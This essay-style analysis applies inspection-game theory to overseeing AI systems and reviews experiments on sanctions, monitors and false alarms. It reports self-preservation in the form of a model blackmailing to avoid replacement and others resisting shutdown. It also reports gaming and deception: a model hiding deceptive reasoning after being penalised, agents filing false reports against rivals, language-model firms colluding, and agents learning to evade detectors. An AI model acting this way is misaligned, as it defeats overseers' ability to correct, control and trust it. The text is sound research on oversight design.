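The inspection game describes this problem. An inspector chooses whether to inspect at the same moment as someone else chooses whether to break a rule, and neither has promised anything in advance. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out the standard solution. Applied to AI oversight, it might use these numbers:

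- Cheating on a task gains the system 0.5.
- An audit always detects cheating, and the system then pays a penalty of 2.
- An audit costs the overseer 1, and catching a cheating system is worth 10.

If the overseer never audits, the system always cheats, so the overseer starts auditing every task. The system then stops cheating, the audits find nothing, and the overseer stops auditing. In the only equilibrium, the overseer audits at random and the system cheats at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

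The system is indifferent between cheating and complying when the expected penalty equals the gain. If y is the audit rate, this happens when 2y = 0.5, so the overseer audits 25 per cent of tasks. The overseer is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the expected benefit of an audit equals its cost. If x is the cheating rate, this happens when 10x = 1, so the system cheats on 10 per cent of tasks.

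Now suppose the overseer raises the penalty to 5. At the old audit rate, cheating would no longer pay, and the system would stop. But the overseer would then cut back on audits until cheating was worthwhile again:

| Penalty | Share of tasks audited | Share of tasks with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% |

The larger penalty saves the overseer money on audits but does not reduce cheating. Cheating falls only if audits become cheaper or catching a cheat becomes more valuable. Halving the cost of an audit, for instance, would halve the cheating rate.

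Severity doesn't change an honest system's expected loss either. If an audit wrongly condemns an honest system 2 per cent of the time, that loss is about 0.01 per task in every row of the table, because larger penalties are imposed less often.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a pair of AI models. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to send the answer for closer checking. Training rewards the auditor for catching bad answers and deducts reward for each audit. In equilibrium, the audit rate equals the solver's gain from a bad answer divided by the difference between its reward for a good answer and its reward for a bad one that the auditor catches. Stronger penalties widen that difference and so lower the audit rate.

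Their model also imposes an extra loss on the auditor for auditing a good answer. The larger that loss, the more misconduct it takes to make auditing worthwhile. If it were 2 in the example above, the system would have to cheat on 25 per cent of tasks, up from 10 per cent, for the overseer to be indifferent between auditing and not auditing.

In Agarwal and colleagues' model, gradual training would not settle at the equilibrium, so they add a controller that keeps changing the rewards. The controller is meant to keep the models near a state where the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely has to act.

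The paradox disappears if the overseer commits to an audit rate. With a penalty of 2, a rate slightly above 25 per cent would deter all cheating, provided the overseer kept to it however little the audits found. Raising the penalty to 5 would then allow a rate just above 10 per cent, as Becker's argument for severity suggests. An announced penalty therefore means little without an equally firm commitment to how often people will investigate.

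The paradox may also be weaker outside equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulate limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles. In smaller ones, chance eventually leaves either all citizens or none committing crimes, and usually none if the penalty is high. Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime also suppress it well, and crime is most likely to take over at intermediate penalties. If inspectors are extremely rare, the size of the penalty stops mattering.

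These results depend on pure imitation, under which a strategy cannot return once everyone has dropped it. An AI system could rediscover cheating through further training, so an overseer should not assume that cheating will disappear permanently.

### How people respond to noisy signals

Economists have tested parts of this theory on students playing for money. In the main experiments, a computer ends the game with a known probability after each round, which makes later rounds count for less, as a discount factor would.

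Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, recruited 240 undergraduates at Ohio State University. Pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round there was a 90 per cent chance of another. The students saw a number instead of each other's choices. It averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had, but included a random error whose typical size was 0, 1.4, 5.7 or 14, depending on the group.

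On a scale where constant defection earns 0 and constant cooperation earns 1, the students' average payoffs were as follows:

| Noise | Students' payoff | Highest equilibrium payoff in theory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.845 | 1 |
| Low | 0.774 | 0.948 |
| Medium | 0.695 | 0.486 |
| High | 0.467 | 0 |

Noise reduced cooperation, but much less sharply than the theory predicts. At high noise, part of the cooperation beyond what the theory predicts probably has nothing to do with deterrence. Students who changed partners after every round, and so could not punish anyone, still earned 0.418, which was not significantly different from the payoff at high noise.

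In theory, the best equilibrium uses grim trigger, which means defecting permanently once a signal falls below a carefully chosen threshold. In all but one of the noise conditions, however, the strategy that best fit the students' choices was to cooperate when the latest number was above a single threshold and defect when it was below, so one good signal was enough to restore cooperation. This resembles a temporary restriction without a fixed term, and it suggests that people do not readily carry out permanent punishments on noisy evidence.

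Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber found even more patience in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). Their 384 participants at Harvard also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a seven in eight chance of another round. In the main conditions, the computer reversed each player's choice one time in eight, and partners saw the resulting move but not the intended one. A player who meant to defect was therefore seven times as likely to appear to defect (probability 0.875) as one who meant to cooperate (0.125).

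Where the payoffs made cooperation possible in equilibrium, players cooperated 63 to 77 per cent of the time immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. Many players said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Common strategies were to retaliate only after two defections in a row and later return to cooperation, or to stop cooperating permanently after two or three bad rounds. Lenient strategies were among the most successful.

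This is the best experimental support for ignoring or merely recording a first alarm, and it is consistent with both a ladder of sanctions and a temporary restriction. However, the errors changed players' actions, so an unintended defection did real harm to the partner and was closer to an accidental offence than to a false alarm. FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts lists one replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

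A later experiment supports the same conclusion. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared perfect signals with noisy ones, some public and some private. Players sustained cooperation in every case. Their strategies were more complex and more lenient under noise, which offset part of the damage from noise.

People do not always forgive repeated failures. Kloosterman (2020), in *Repeated partnerships with multiple equilibria and imperfect monitoring*, found that participants in partnerships with a known number of rounds permanently stopped making an effort after enough failed projects, much like an overseer who allows several warnings before a permanent shutdown. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2015) found that people left joint projects with uncertain results too often when they could work alone instead. An overseer with an attractive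 alternative may likewise end a useful deployment too soon.

### Costly punishment on unreliable evidence

In the prisoner's dilemma, players punish by withdrawing cooperation. In two other experiments, players could pay to reduce someone else's earnings, which is closer to what an overseer does when it gives up useful work to restrict a system.

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, put 339 students at the University of New South Wales into groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and either kept them all or put them all into a common fund. Each contribution paid 10 points to every member of the group. Members earned 20 points each if nobody contributed and 30 each if everybody did. In the noisy version, the public record showed a contributor as a non-contributor 10 per cent of the time, but never the reverse.

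After seeing the record, students in some groups could punish one another. Each point spent on regular punishment took 3 points from the target, who could lose no more than that round's earnings. Strong punishment took 6 points for each point spent, with no such limit. The table gives average earnings per round after all punishment costs, along with average contributions in the noisy version.

| Punishment available | Earnings, accurate records | Earnings, noisy records | Contributions, noisy records |
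|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.80 | 22.02 | 4.04 |
| Regular | 23.66 | 19.10 | 9.60 |
| Strong | 25.45 | 23.48 | 16.04 |

With noisy records, regular punishment more than doubled contributions but left people with the lowest earnings. Those earnings were significantly lower than under strong punishment, but not significantly lower than under no punishment in the main comparison of groups. Part of the reason for the low earnings is that students who were punished after contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round.

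This result is a reason to avoid sanctions that are too weak to deter misconduct. In the running example, a one-period suspension is too short to deter cheating, so the overseer loses from both the suspensions and the misconduct. But the experiment does not favour permanent shutdown, because strong punishment there cost the target six times as much as it cost the punisher, whereas shutting down a useful system may hurt the overseer as much as the system.

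In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) varied the quality of the evidence. In Bonn, 192 participants played ten rounds in groups of four. Players chose how much of 20 units to contribute, and each then saw a figure for every other player's contribution. Depending on the group, the figure was correct always, 90 per cent of the time or half of the time, and was otherwise a random number.

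People punished more when the evidence was poor, although the researchers had expected them to punish less. With accurate figures, players punished on 12.8 per cent of occasions. With figures that were wrong half the time, they did so on 25.2 per cent, though each punishment was slightly milder. Groups with accurate figures achieved 56 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation, and groups with the worst figures achieved 10 per cent. Groups with equally bad figures but no power to punish achieved 44 per cent.

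Even modest errors eventually reduced gains. In the last five rounds, groups with accurate figures achieved 69 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 44 per cent for groups whose figures were right nine times out of ten, although this difference was only weakly significant.

The participants in Bonn punished readily on nearly worthless evidence, and everyone was worse off. This is the opposite of the credibility problem in the theory, where the concern is that an overseer will forgive too readily. For an overseer with a poor monitor, a rule that forbids punishment below a set standard of evidence may be as important as one that requires punishment above it.

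Grechenig and colleagues go further and conclude that intermediate sanctions are probably a mistake. In their view, the evidence justifies either the full penalty or none. That would count against graduated sanctions, but their experiment did not test the claim, because it varied the accuracy of the evidence and not how punishment worked. Players also could not build up a record against anyone, because the computer reassigned their labels each round. Ambrus and Greiner also hid identities from one round to the next. Neither experiment therefore provides much evidence about a ladder of sanctions, which depends on such a record.

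### From students to developers

An AI developer would probably be less willing to punish than the students in the experiments were. The students earned a few tens of dollars for an hour or two of play, so carrying out a threat cost them very little. A developer that shuts down its leading model may lose much of its revenue, and its staff and customers will argue for leniency.

The players in the experiments were also equals. Each could cheat, retaliate or take offence, and none had announced a rule in advance. A developer can write its rule down, automate the first response and let outsiders check whether staff follow it, which would reduce both excessive forgiveness and hasty punishment. The experiments are better evidence of how people act without these measures, such as when a small team has to decide quickly what an alarm means.

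Students in the game who were punished unfairly contributed less afterward, perhaps because they resented it. Experiments on humans can't show whether anything similar happens in an AI system.

Developers' own conduct provides a little direct evidence. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the strongest models continually test the containment. A model also needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

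OpenAI thus chose temporary restriction and made the return to normal work depend on changes to training conditions. Those changes may deter cheating more than the lost days do, because a system without internet access has fewer opportunities to cheat. The September pause also covered all of the most capable models, so it imposed no special loss on the one that had gone online. It looks more like time to repair containment than a penalty.

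Both pauses followed real incidents. They show that a leading developer will give up about two weeks of important work when it knows something has gone wrong, but not how it responds to an alarm that is probably false. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unresolved flags would test that. It would be useful to know how often staff miss the deadline, how often they then pause the activity, and whether they still pause it after a long run of false alarms.

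## Whether sanctions change what AI systems do

Even if an overseer carries out every penalty it announces, the penalties may not deter an AI system. The deterrence condition assumes that a system weighs what it gains by cheating against what it expects to lose from an alarm. An AI system might instead ignore penalties, forget them between sessions, or react to them in ways the theory doesn't cover.

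### Reasoning, training and containment

A sanction can affect an AI system's conduct in three ways:

- The system reasons about the penalty while it works. It knows the rule from its instructions, or remembers earlier penalties, and decides that cheating is not worth the risk.
- The developer trains the system on the penalty. Each alarm lowers the system's reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to alarms less common.
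- The penalty limits what the system can do. A suspended system can't cheat, whatever it knows or wants.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes reward penalties for agents that learn from operational restrictions for agents built on language models, up to permanent exclusion for repeat or severe violators.

Reasoning and training can deter misconduct, while containment only limits the harm. If a system does not respond to penalties, the overseer gains nothing by finding the lightest penalty that outweighs the temptation to misbehave. A sanction then helps only by keeping a bad system switched off. That favours shutdown at the first alarm, which removes a bad system much sooner than the eight-alarm rule or the lottery does. A good system that ignores penalties would behave well without them, so penalising it has no benefit.

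Training can deter a system that doesn't know a rule exists. If the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the system's reward at every alarm, training in the running example favours good behaviour when the deduction is more than about 1.3, the same threshold as for a system that reasons about the penalty. With a deduction of about that size, a harmless habit that caused a false alarm 40 per cent of the time would reduce the reward by about 0.5 per period, so the system would tend to lose the habit.

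The weakness of this method is that it rewards a system for avoiding alarms, which it can do by behaving well or by hiding its misbehaviour better. Kovařík and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI penalised its o3 model for deceptive reasoning. The model eventually learned to hide the signs of that reasoning but kept the behaviour. Permanent shutdown can't improve a system's later conduct, because the system never runs again. It can affect conduct only if the system anticipates it or if the developer trains a successor on the record of what happened.

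### Agents without memory

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents that jointly maintain a shared knowledge base. Many such agents remember nothing between interactions, so an agent sanctioned in one round may not know about it in the next. Johnson concludes that sanctions can't rely on these agents learning from them, so software has to enforce the sanctions by restricting access.

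Johnson's ladder of sanctions starts with warnings, then limits how often an agent can act, then suspends it, and finally bans it. The visible steps may deter agents that have memories, as well as attentive operators (the people or companies that run the agents). For agents without memory, the steps only contain the harm, with limits slowing a misbehaving agent down and suspension stopping it for a while.

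In the oversight game, an agent that cares about nothing beyond the current session has a discount factor of zero. The right side of the deterrence condition is then zero, so no penalty on later sessions can outweigh even a small gain now. The overseer can make up for the agent's lack of memory between sessions by telling each new session about the rule and the agent's record, and Johnson's protocol lets agents and operators look up their status. This information deters an agent only if the agent also cares about later sessions. If it doesn't, the overseer can impose the penalty in the current session, for example by removing a tool the agent needs to finish its task.

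The protocol also notifies the operator when an agent reaches the higher steps. An operator remembers earlier sanctions and may lose money from the next one, so sanctions can deter the operator even if they can't deter the agent. This is less useful to a developer overseeing its own model, because the developer is the operator.

Johnson treats malfunctions separately from misconduct. Random errors, such as duplicate submissions or badly formatted files, suggest a fault, while a consistent bias suggests intent. An agent that seems faulty goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its work waits in a low-priority queue, but it does not move up the ladder of sanctions. If nobody repairs it in time, the ordinary sanctions apply. Quarantine would protect well-behaved systems from some false alarms, although a dishonest agent might learn to disguise its misconduct as random error.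 Johnson simulated the protocol with 100 agents, but none of the runs triggered the graduated sanctions, so the simulation provides no evidence about how well they work.

Containment can weaken as agents learn from one another's punishments. In an experiment in *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), a platform with 100 harmless agents and 10 malicious ones banned a fifth of the malicious agents in each of five rounds. After each ban, the remaining malicious agents saw the banned agents' public actions and adjusted their own behaviour. The platform detected about 90 per cent of malicious agents on average at first and about 75 per cent later, and it banned no harmless agents. Critics of warnings worry about this kind of loss, which was moderate here but occurred despite permanent removal.

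### Removal after reports from rivals

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied how to decide which agents to remove when the evidence comes from other agents, some of them dishonest. Agents built on a language model competed for 15 rounds in three simulated environments:

- In social media marketing, each agent promoted a product, and 64 simulated users voted for the posts they preferred.
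- In a chatbot contest, two agents at a time answered the same request, and five simulated users chose between the answers.
- In a fishery, agents decided how many fish to take from a shared lake, which could recover only if they left enough.

Each environment had written rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising policies. Any agent could report another for breaking them. The only penalty was permanent removal, after which the agent earned nothing.

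Half of the agents in each run were bad. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of them by training the model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They produced others by instructing the model to win aggressively, sometimes with hints or direct orders to misuse the reports.

At first, any report removed the agent it named. The bad agents with the unrelated training broke more rules than the good ones and also filed false reports to remove rivals, although nobody had trained or told them to. In marketing and the chatbot contest, the rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same bad agents mostly reported real violations, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too. Bad agents told to win aggressively did file false reports there, and those reports removed most of the agents within three rounds.

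In the oversight game, the false-alarm rate p depends only on the monitor, but here bad agents could raise it for any rival they chose. So an overseer who lets AI systems monitor one another can't measure p once and assume it will stay the same.

#### Five ways of handling a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- Naive removes any agent that another agent reports.
- Checked asks a small language model to check each report, and removes the target only if the checker confirms a violation.
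- Backfire does the same, but removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report.
- RepVote gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target, and the checker looks at the case only when that score reaches 2/3.
- EscRepVote works like RepVote, but each further false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the one before.

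Under RepVote, an agent with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

EscRepVote replaces f with 3 × (1 + 2 + ... + f). A new agent's reputation starts at 2/3 under both mechanisms, so one report from that agent is enough to start a check. The agent's first false report lowers its reputation to 1/2 under RepVote and 1/3 under EscRepVote.

Under RepVote, an agent can return to its original reputation of 2/3 by filing two accurate reports for every false one. A dishonest agent could keep this up indefinitely. Under EscRepVote, the agent needs 6 accurate reports to make up for one false report, 18 for two and 36 for three. Out of 300 reports, an agent could file 100 false ones under RepVote and still end with its original reputation, but only 9 under EscRepVote.

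Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by comparing the share of rule-breakers it removed with the share of compliant agents it removed. Random removal scores 1, and higher is better. The three environments and four kinds of bad agent gave 12 settings.

| Mechanism | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings in which it came first or second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 3 |
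| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 6 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 11 |

Backfire removes an agent after one rejected report, much as grim trigger does after one alarm. It came first in five settings, all with bad agents whose instructions encouraged or ordered them to misuse reports. But it also had the lowest score in the table, because it removed good agents that had made honest mistakes. EscRepVote gives less weight to an agent's reports after a false one, but never removes the agent for it. It came first in four settings and never did badly, which matters to an overseer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

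#### What the comparison leaves out

EscRepVote does not test graduated sanctions for misconduct. Its escalation applies to a reporter's credibility, and an agent with a confirmed violation faces permanent removal under all five mechanisms. The study supports giving less weight to monitors that have often been wrong, but it doesn't show whether a warning or a suspension would work better than removal.

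The study also doesn't measure deterrence. Its scores depend on which agents each mechanism removed, and they don't show whether the remaining agents broke fewer rules. Agents could see a list of removed agents but weren't told directly which reports the checker had rejected, so a false reporter under EscRepVote had little chance to notice that it was losing influence.

Ye and Steinhardt leave temporary suspension and limits on activity to future research. They expect these penalties to do less damage when the evidence is wrong, but also to weaken the incentive to obey the rules.

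### A ladder of warnings, fines and suspensions

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a ladder of sanctions on language models in *Institutional AI*. In their simulated market, two firms sold the same two products, and each firm was run by a language model told to maximise its long-run profit. Prices fell as total output rose. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one product. Earlier research had found that language models do this without being told to collude and without exchanging messages.

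The experiment compared a market with no rules, one where the models' instructions banned collusion, and one with an enforced ladder of sanctions. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of the six pairings.

The ladder worked as follows:

1. A program checked public market data for signs of collusion, such as a firm concentrating on one product. It used fixed thresholds and no language model.
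2. When it found such signs, the firm received a warning, which cost nothing.
3. If the signs continued, the firm paid fines. These rose from 35 per cent of a round's profit to 75 per cent and then 100 per cent, with a minimum of $200.
4. If coordination persisted for long enough, the firm could face suspension for a fixed number of rounds, during which it produced nothing.

Firms could also move back down. Warnings and suspensions expired, and two clean rounds in a row earned a credit that lowered the fine by one level. Before each round, each firm saw a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

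| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The ladder reduced the average collusion score in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect. Grok-4 Fast colluded less under the ban (its score fell from 3.20 to 2.40), but GPT-5 Mini colluded more (2.93 to 3.60).

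Most enforcement took place on the lower steps, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions over the 90 runs. The software rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the coordination had not lasted long enough. Firms could keep colluding after a warning or a fine, so containment can explain little of the improvement. The models must have changed their behaviour in response to something they read. The experiment is therefore the best available evidence that graduated sanctions can influence language models while they work.

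It is less certain that the penalties themselves caused the difference. The notices also advised firms to comply by diversifying and avoiding lasting specialisation, and a model might have followed this advice regardless of the fines. The written ban also told the models not to specialise, but it didn't include their current status or say that they were under review. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines or suspensions, would have helped separate the effect of the penalties from that of the notices.

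The outcome measure is also a problem because the detector and the collusion score both used concentration and specialisation. The models could have learned to keep both low while restricting output in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. Total profits were about 16 per cent lower than in the market without rules, but the fines caused some of that drop.

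The paper's condition for deterrence is that the probability of enforcement multiplied by the expected loss must be at least as large as the extra profit from collusion. Like Liu's inequality, it leaves out the false-alarm rate. In the running example, it gives a necessary penalty of 0.5/0.40, or 1.25 periods of honest deployment, which is close to the correct figure of 1.3. If the false-alarm rate were 0.25, it would still give 1.25, but the correct figure would be about 3.4. The paper doesn't report how often the detector flagged firms that were competing fairly, so its results don't show how the ladder performs with a noisy monitor.

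In the experiment, an enforced ladder of sanctions worked better than no rules and better than a written ban. No condition used permanent exclusion or the same penalty for every offence. The experiment did not compare the ladder with permanent shutdown, temporary restriction alone or a shutdown lottery.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also propose using the record of warnings, fines and recoveries to train models. Developers could train a model to imitate firms that complied, or to maximise profit after penalties. The researchers have not tested this idea, and such training could also teach a model to avoid the detector.

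### Language models in repeated games

Researchers have also had language models play the kinds of repeated games that deterrence theory comes from. Some of these experiments test how a model responds when another player defects, while others give the model itself something to lose.

Language models often tolerate some defection. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fontana and colleagues, in which three older models played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that defected at random. Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 tended not to defect first, and their behaviour changed sharply when the opponent's defection rate reached about 30 per cent.

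Models can also punish briefly and then stop. In a market experiment in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the researchers made one firm raise its output to 5.6 units in round 6. The model running the other firm retaliated by producing 5. When the first firm cut its output to 2.5 in the next round, the model returned to 3.75. This resembles a short suspension, but it is a single demonstration. The model was also the one punishing, so the result is better evidence of how a language model might act as an overseer than of how one would respond to oversight.

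The evidence on how models respond to possible punishment is mixed. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a game where four players each decide how many of 20 tokens to put into a common fund. Human players usually contribute more when they can pay to punish one another. The option to punish did not raise the models' contributions, and the models tended to punish players who had contributed.

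Teo also tested whether the models took the future into account. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, as repeated-game theory predicts. The smaller ones contributed about the same in both cases. But even the largest model almost never contributed less in a round it knew was the last, when it had nothing further to gain from cooperating. Teo concludes that the models recognise the type of game and don't work out the consequences step by step. Teo's models are old and fairly small. In Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, which Teo cites, capable models do defect in the final round. Repeated-game theory may therefore describe capable systems better, including their incentive to cheat shortly before a known retirement date.

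Changes in the stakes affect models in ways the theory doesn't predict. Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten increases the gain from defecting and the loss from punishment in proportion, so a player who follows the deterrence condition would act as before. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with different payoff sizes. They defected very often when the stakes were very low. As the stakes rose, Mistral Large defected more, while GPT-4o tended to defect less. An overseer therefore can't assume that a penalty calibrated on one model will deter another.

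Memory may help less than the argument about forgetful agents suggests. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that language models cooperated less when they could recall more of the past. The models played repeated games with a discount factor of 0.99, the same as in the running example. A system can learn from past penalties only if it knows or reads about them, but a long record may also give it more reasons to stop cooperating.

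All these results may depend on how the researchers worded the game. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that such experiments need checks that vary the model's persona, its memory format and the wording of the instructions while keeping the game the same. Without these checks, two penalties might seem to have different effects only because the instructions described them differently.

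### Threats of replacement and shutdown

Developers and researchers have also tested how models respond to information that they are about to be shut down or replaced. Kovařík and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. In one scenario, the model received information that a different model would replace it, and in 84 per cent of runs it resorted to blackmail by threatening to reveal an extramarital affair.

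Such extreme reactions are much rarer across a wider range of situations. *The Shadow Self* (2026) tested 21 models in 1,396 scenarios. The rate of resisting shutdown was 12.7 per cent for GPT-4.1, 13.5 per cent for Claude 4.5, 17.8 per cent for GPT-5 and 20.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5. The same four models had blackmail rates of about 1 per cent or less. In about 41 per cent of the scenarios, no model did anything risky.

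Deterrence requires a system to take its future into account, as a model does when it acts to avoid replacement. It also requires that the system can lower its risk of shutdown by behaving well. The blackmail scenario didn't test deterrence, because the model was going to be replaced however well it behaved.

A well-behaved system that sets off a false alarm under permanent shutdown is in a similar position, since it faces shutdown despite having behaved well. Suppose, for illustration, that one system in ten would resist. If 100 well-behaved copies were running, and each was shut down at its first alarm and immediately replaced, there would be two wrongful shutdowns per period and an attempt at resistance about every five periods. Under the shutdown lottery, which acts on 1.4 per cent of alarms, there would be an attempt about every 365 periods. The formal models leave out this drawback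 of frequent shutdowns because they assume that a system can't interfere with its own punishment.

A related experiment suggests that the size of the loss matters. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 choices, each pairing one of 14 goals with one of 18 harms. The model could harm someone to preserve its assigned goal, or refuse and lose the goal. Separately, the researchers had the model compare the goals by importance and the harms by severity. Added together, these two ratings explained more than half of the variation in a set of choices that the researchers had held back for testing. The model leaned more towards harm when the goal was more important.

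If sanctions work the same way, a system would have more reason to resist a permanent shutdown, which ends its pursuit of a goal, than a two-period suspension, which only delays it. This would favor milder penalties even if there were no false alarms. But it is an inference, because Jaipersaud and Creager varied the goals and the harms but not the length of a sanction.

They then placed 94 of the conflicts in a simulated mailbox, where the model could read messages and take actions. Harmful actions were much less common when the model had to work out the situation for itself:

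| What the model knew at the start | Runs ending in a harmful action |
|---|---|
| The facts, and that only the harmful action would save the goal | 45.3% |
| The facts only | 25.4% |
| Neither, so it had to search the mailbox | 2.8% |

The last figure is low mostly because the model failed to resolve the conflict. In 84 per cent of those runs, it neither took the harmful action nor refused it. A more capable model might resolve the conflict more often, so the low figure is limited reassurance. Deterrence can work through a system's reasoning only if an overseer tells it about the penalties, but the overseer need not give it information or access that it could use to prevent them.

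### The missing comparison

None of these experiments put the same agents under all four rules, with the same monitor and the same false-alarm rate. Ye and Steinhardt varied how evidence was handled but kept permanent removal throughout. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared one ladder of sanctions with no enforcement. The simulation of agents fighting through a pit compared fixed and graduated exclusions but had no false accusations.

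Such a comparison might use the numbers from the running example. AI agents would work on a series of tasks in which they could gain 0.5 by cheating. The researchers would know from their own records when an agent had cheated, and would generate alarms at random with the example's error rates. Different groups of agents would face shutdown at the first alarm, a two-period suspension, shutdown after 1.4 per cent of alarms, or seven warnings followed by shutdown. Another group would face no penalties, and a final group would receive the same notices as the punished agents but no penalties.

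The main measure should be how often an agent cheats while it is active. A rule that reduces total cheating but not this rate contains agents without deterring them. Researchers should also record what agents do when they learn of a penalty, including any attempt to prevent it.

In theory, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would never cheat under any of the four rules, so any difference between the groups would show where real systems depart from the theory. More cheating under the lottery than under suspension would suggest that agents treat a small risk of shutdown as no risk. If agents cheated freely until they had used most of their warnings, they would be ignoring the protection that unused warnings give them against false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would require longer suspensions, more frequent shutdowns in the lottery and a new limit on warnings. Repeating the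 experiment at that rate would test whether agents respond to these changes as the theory predicts.
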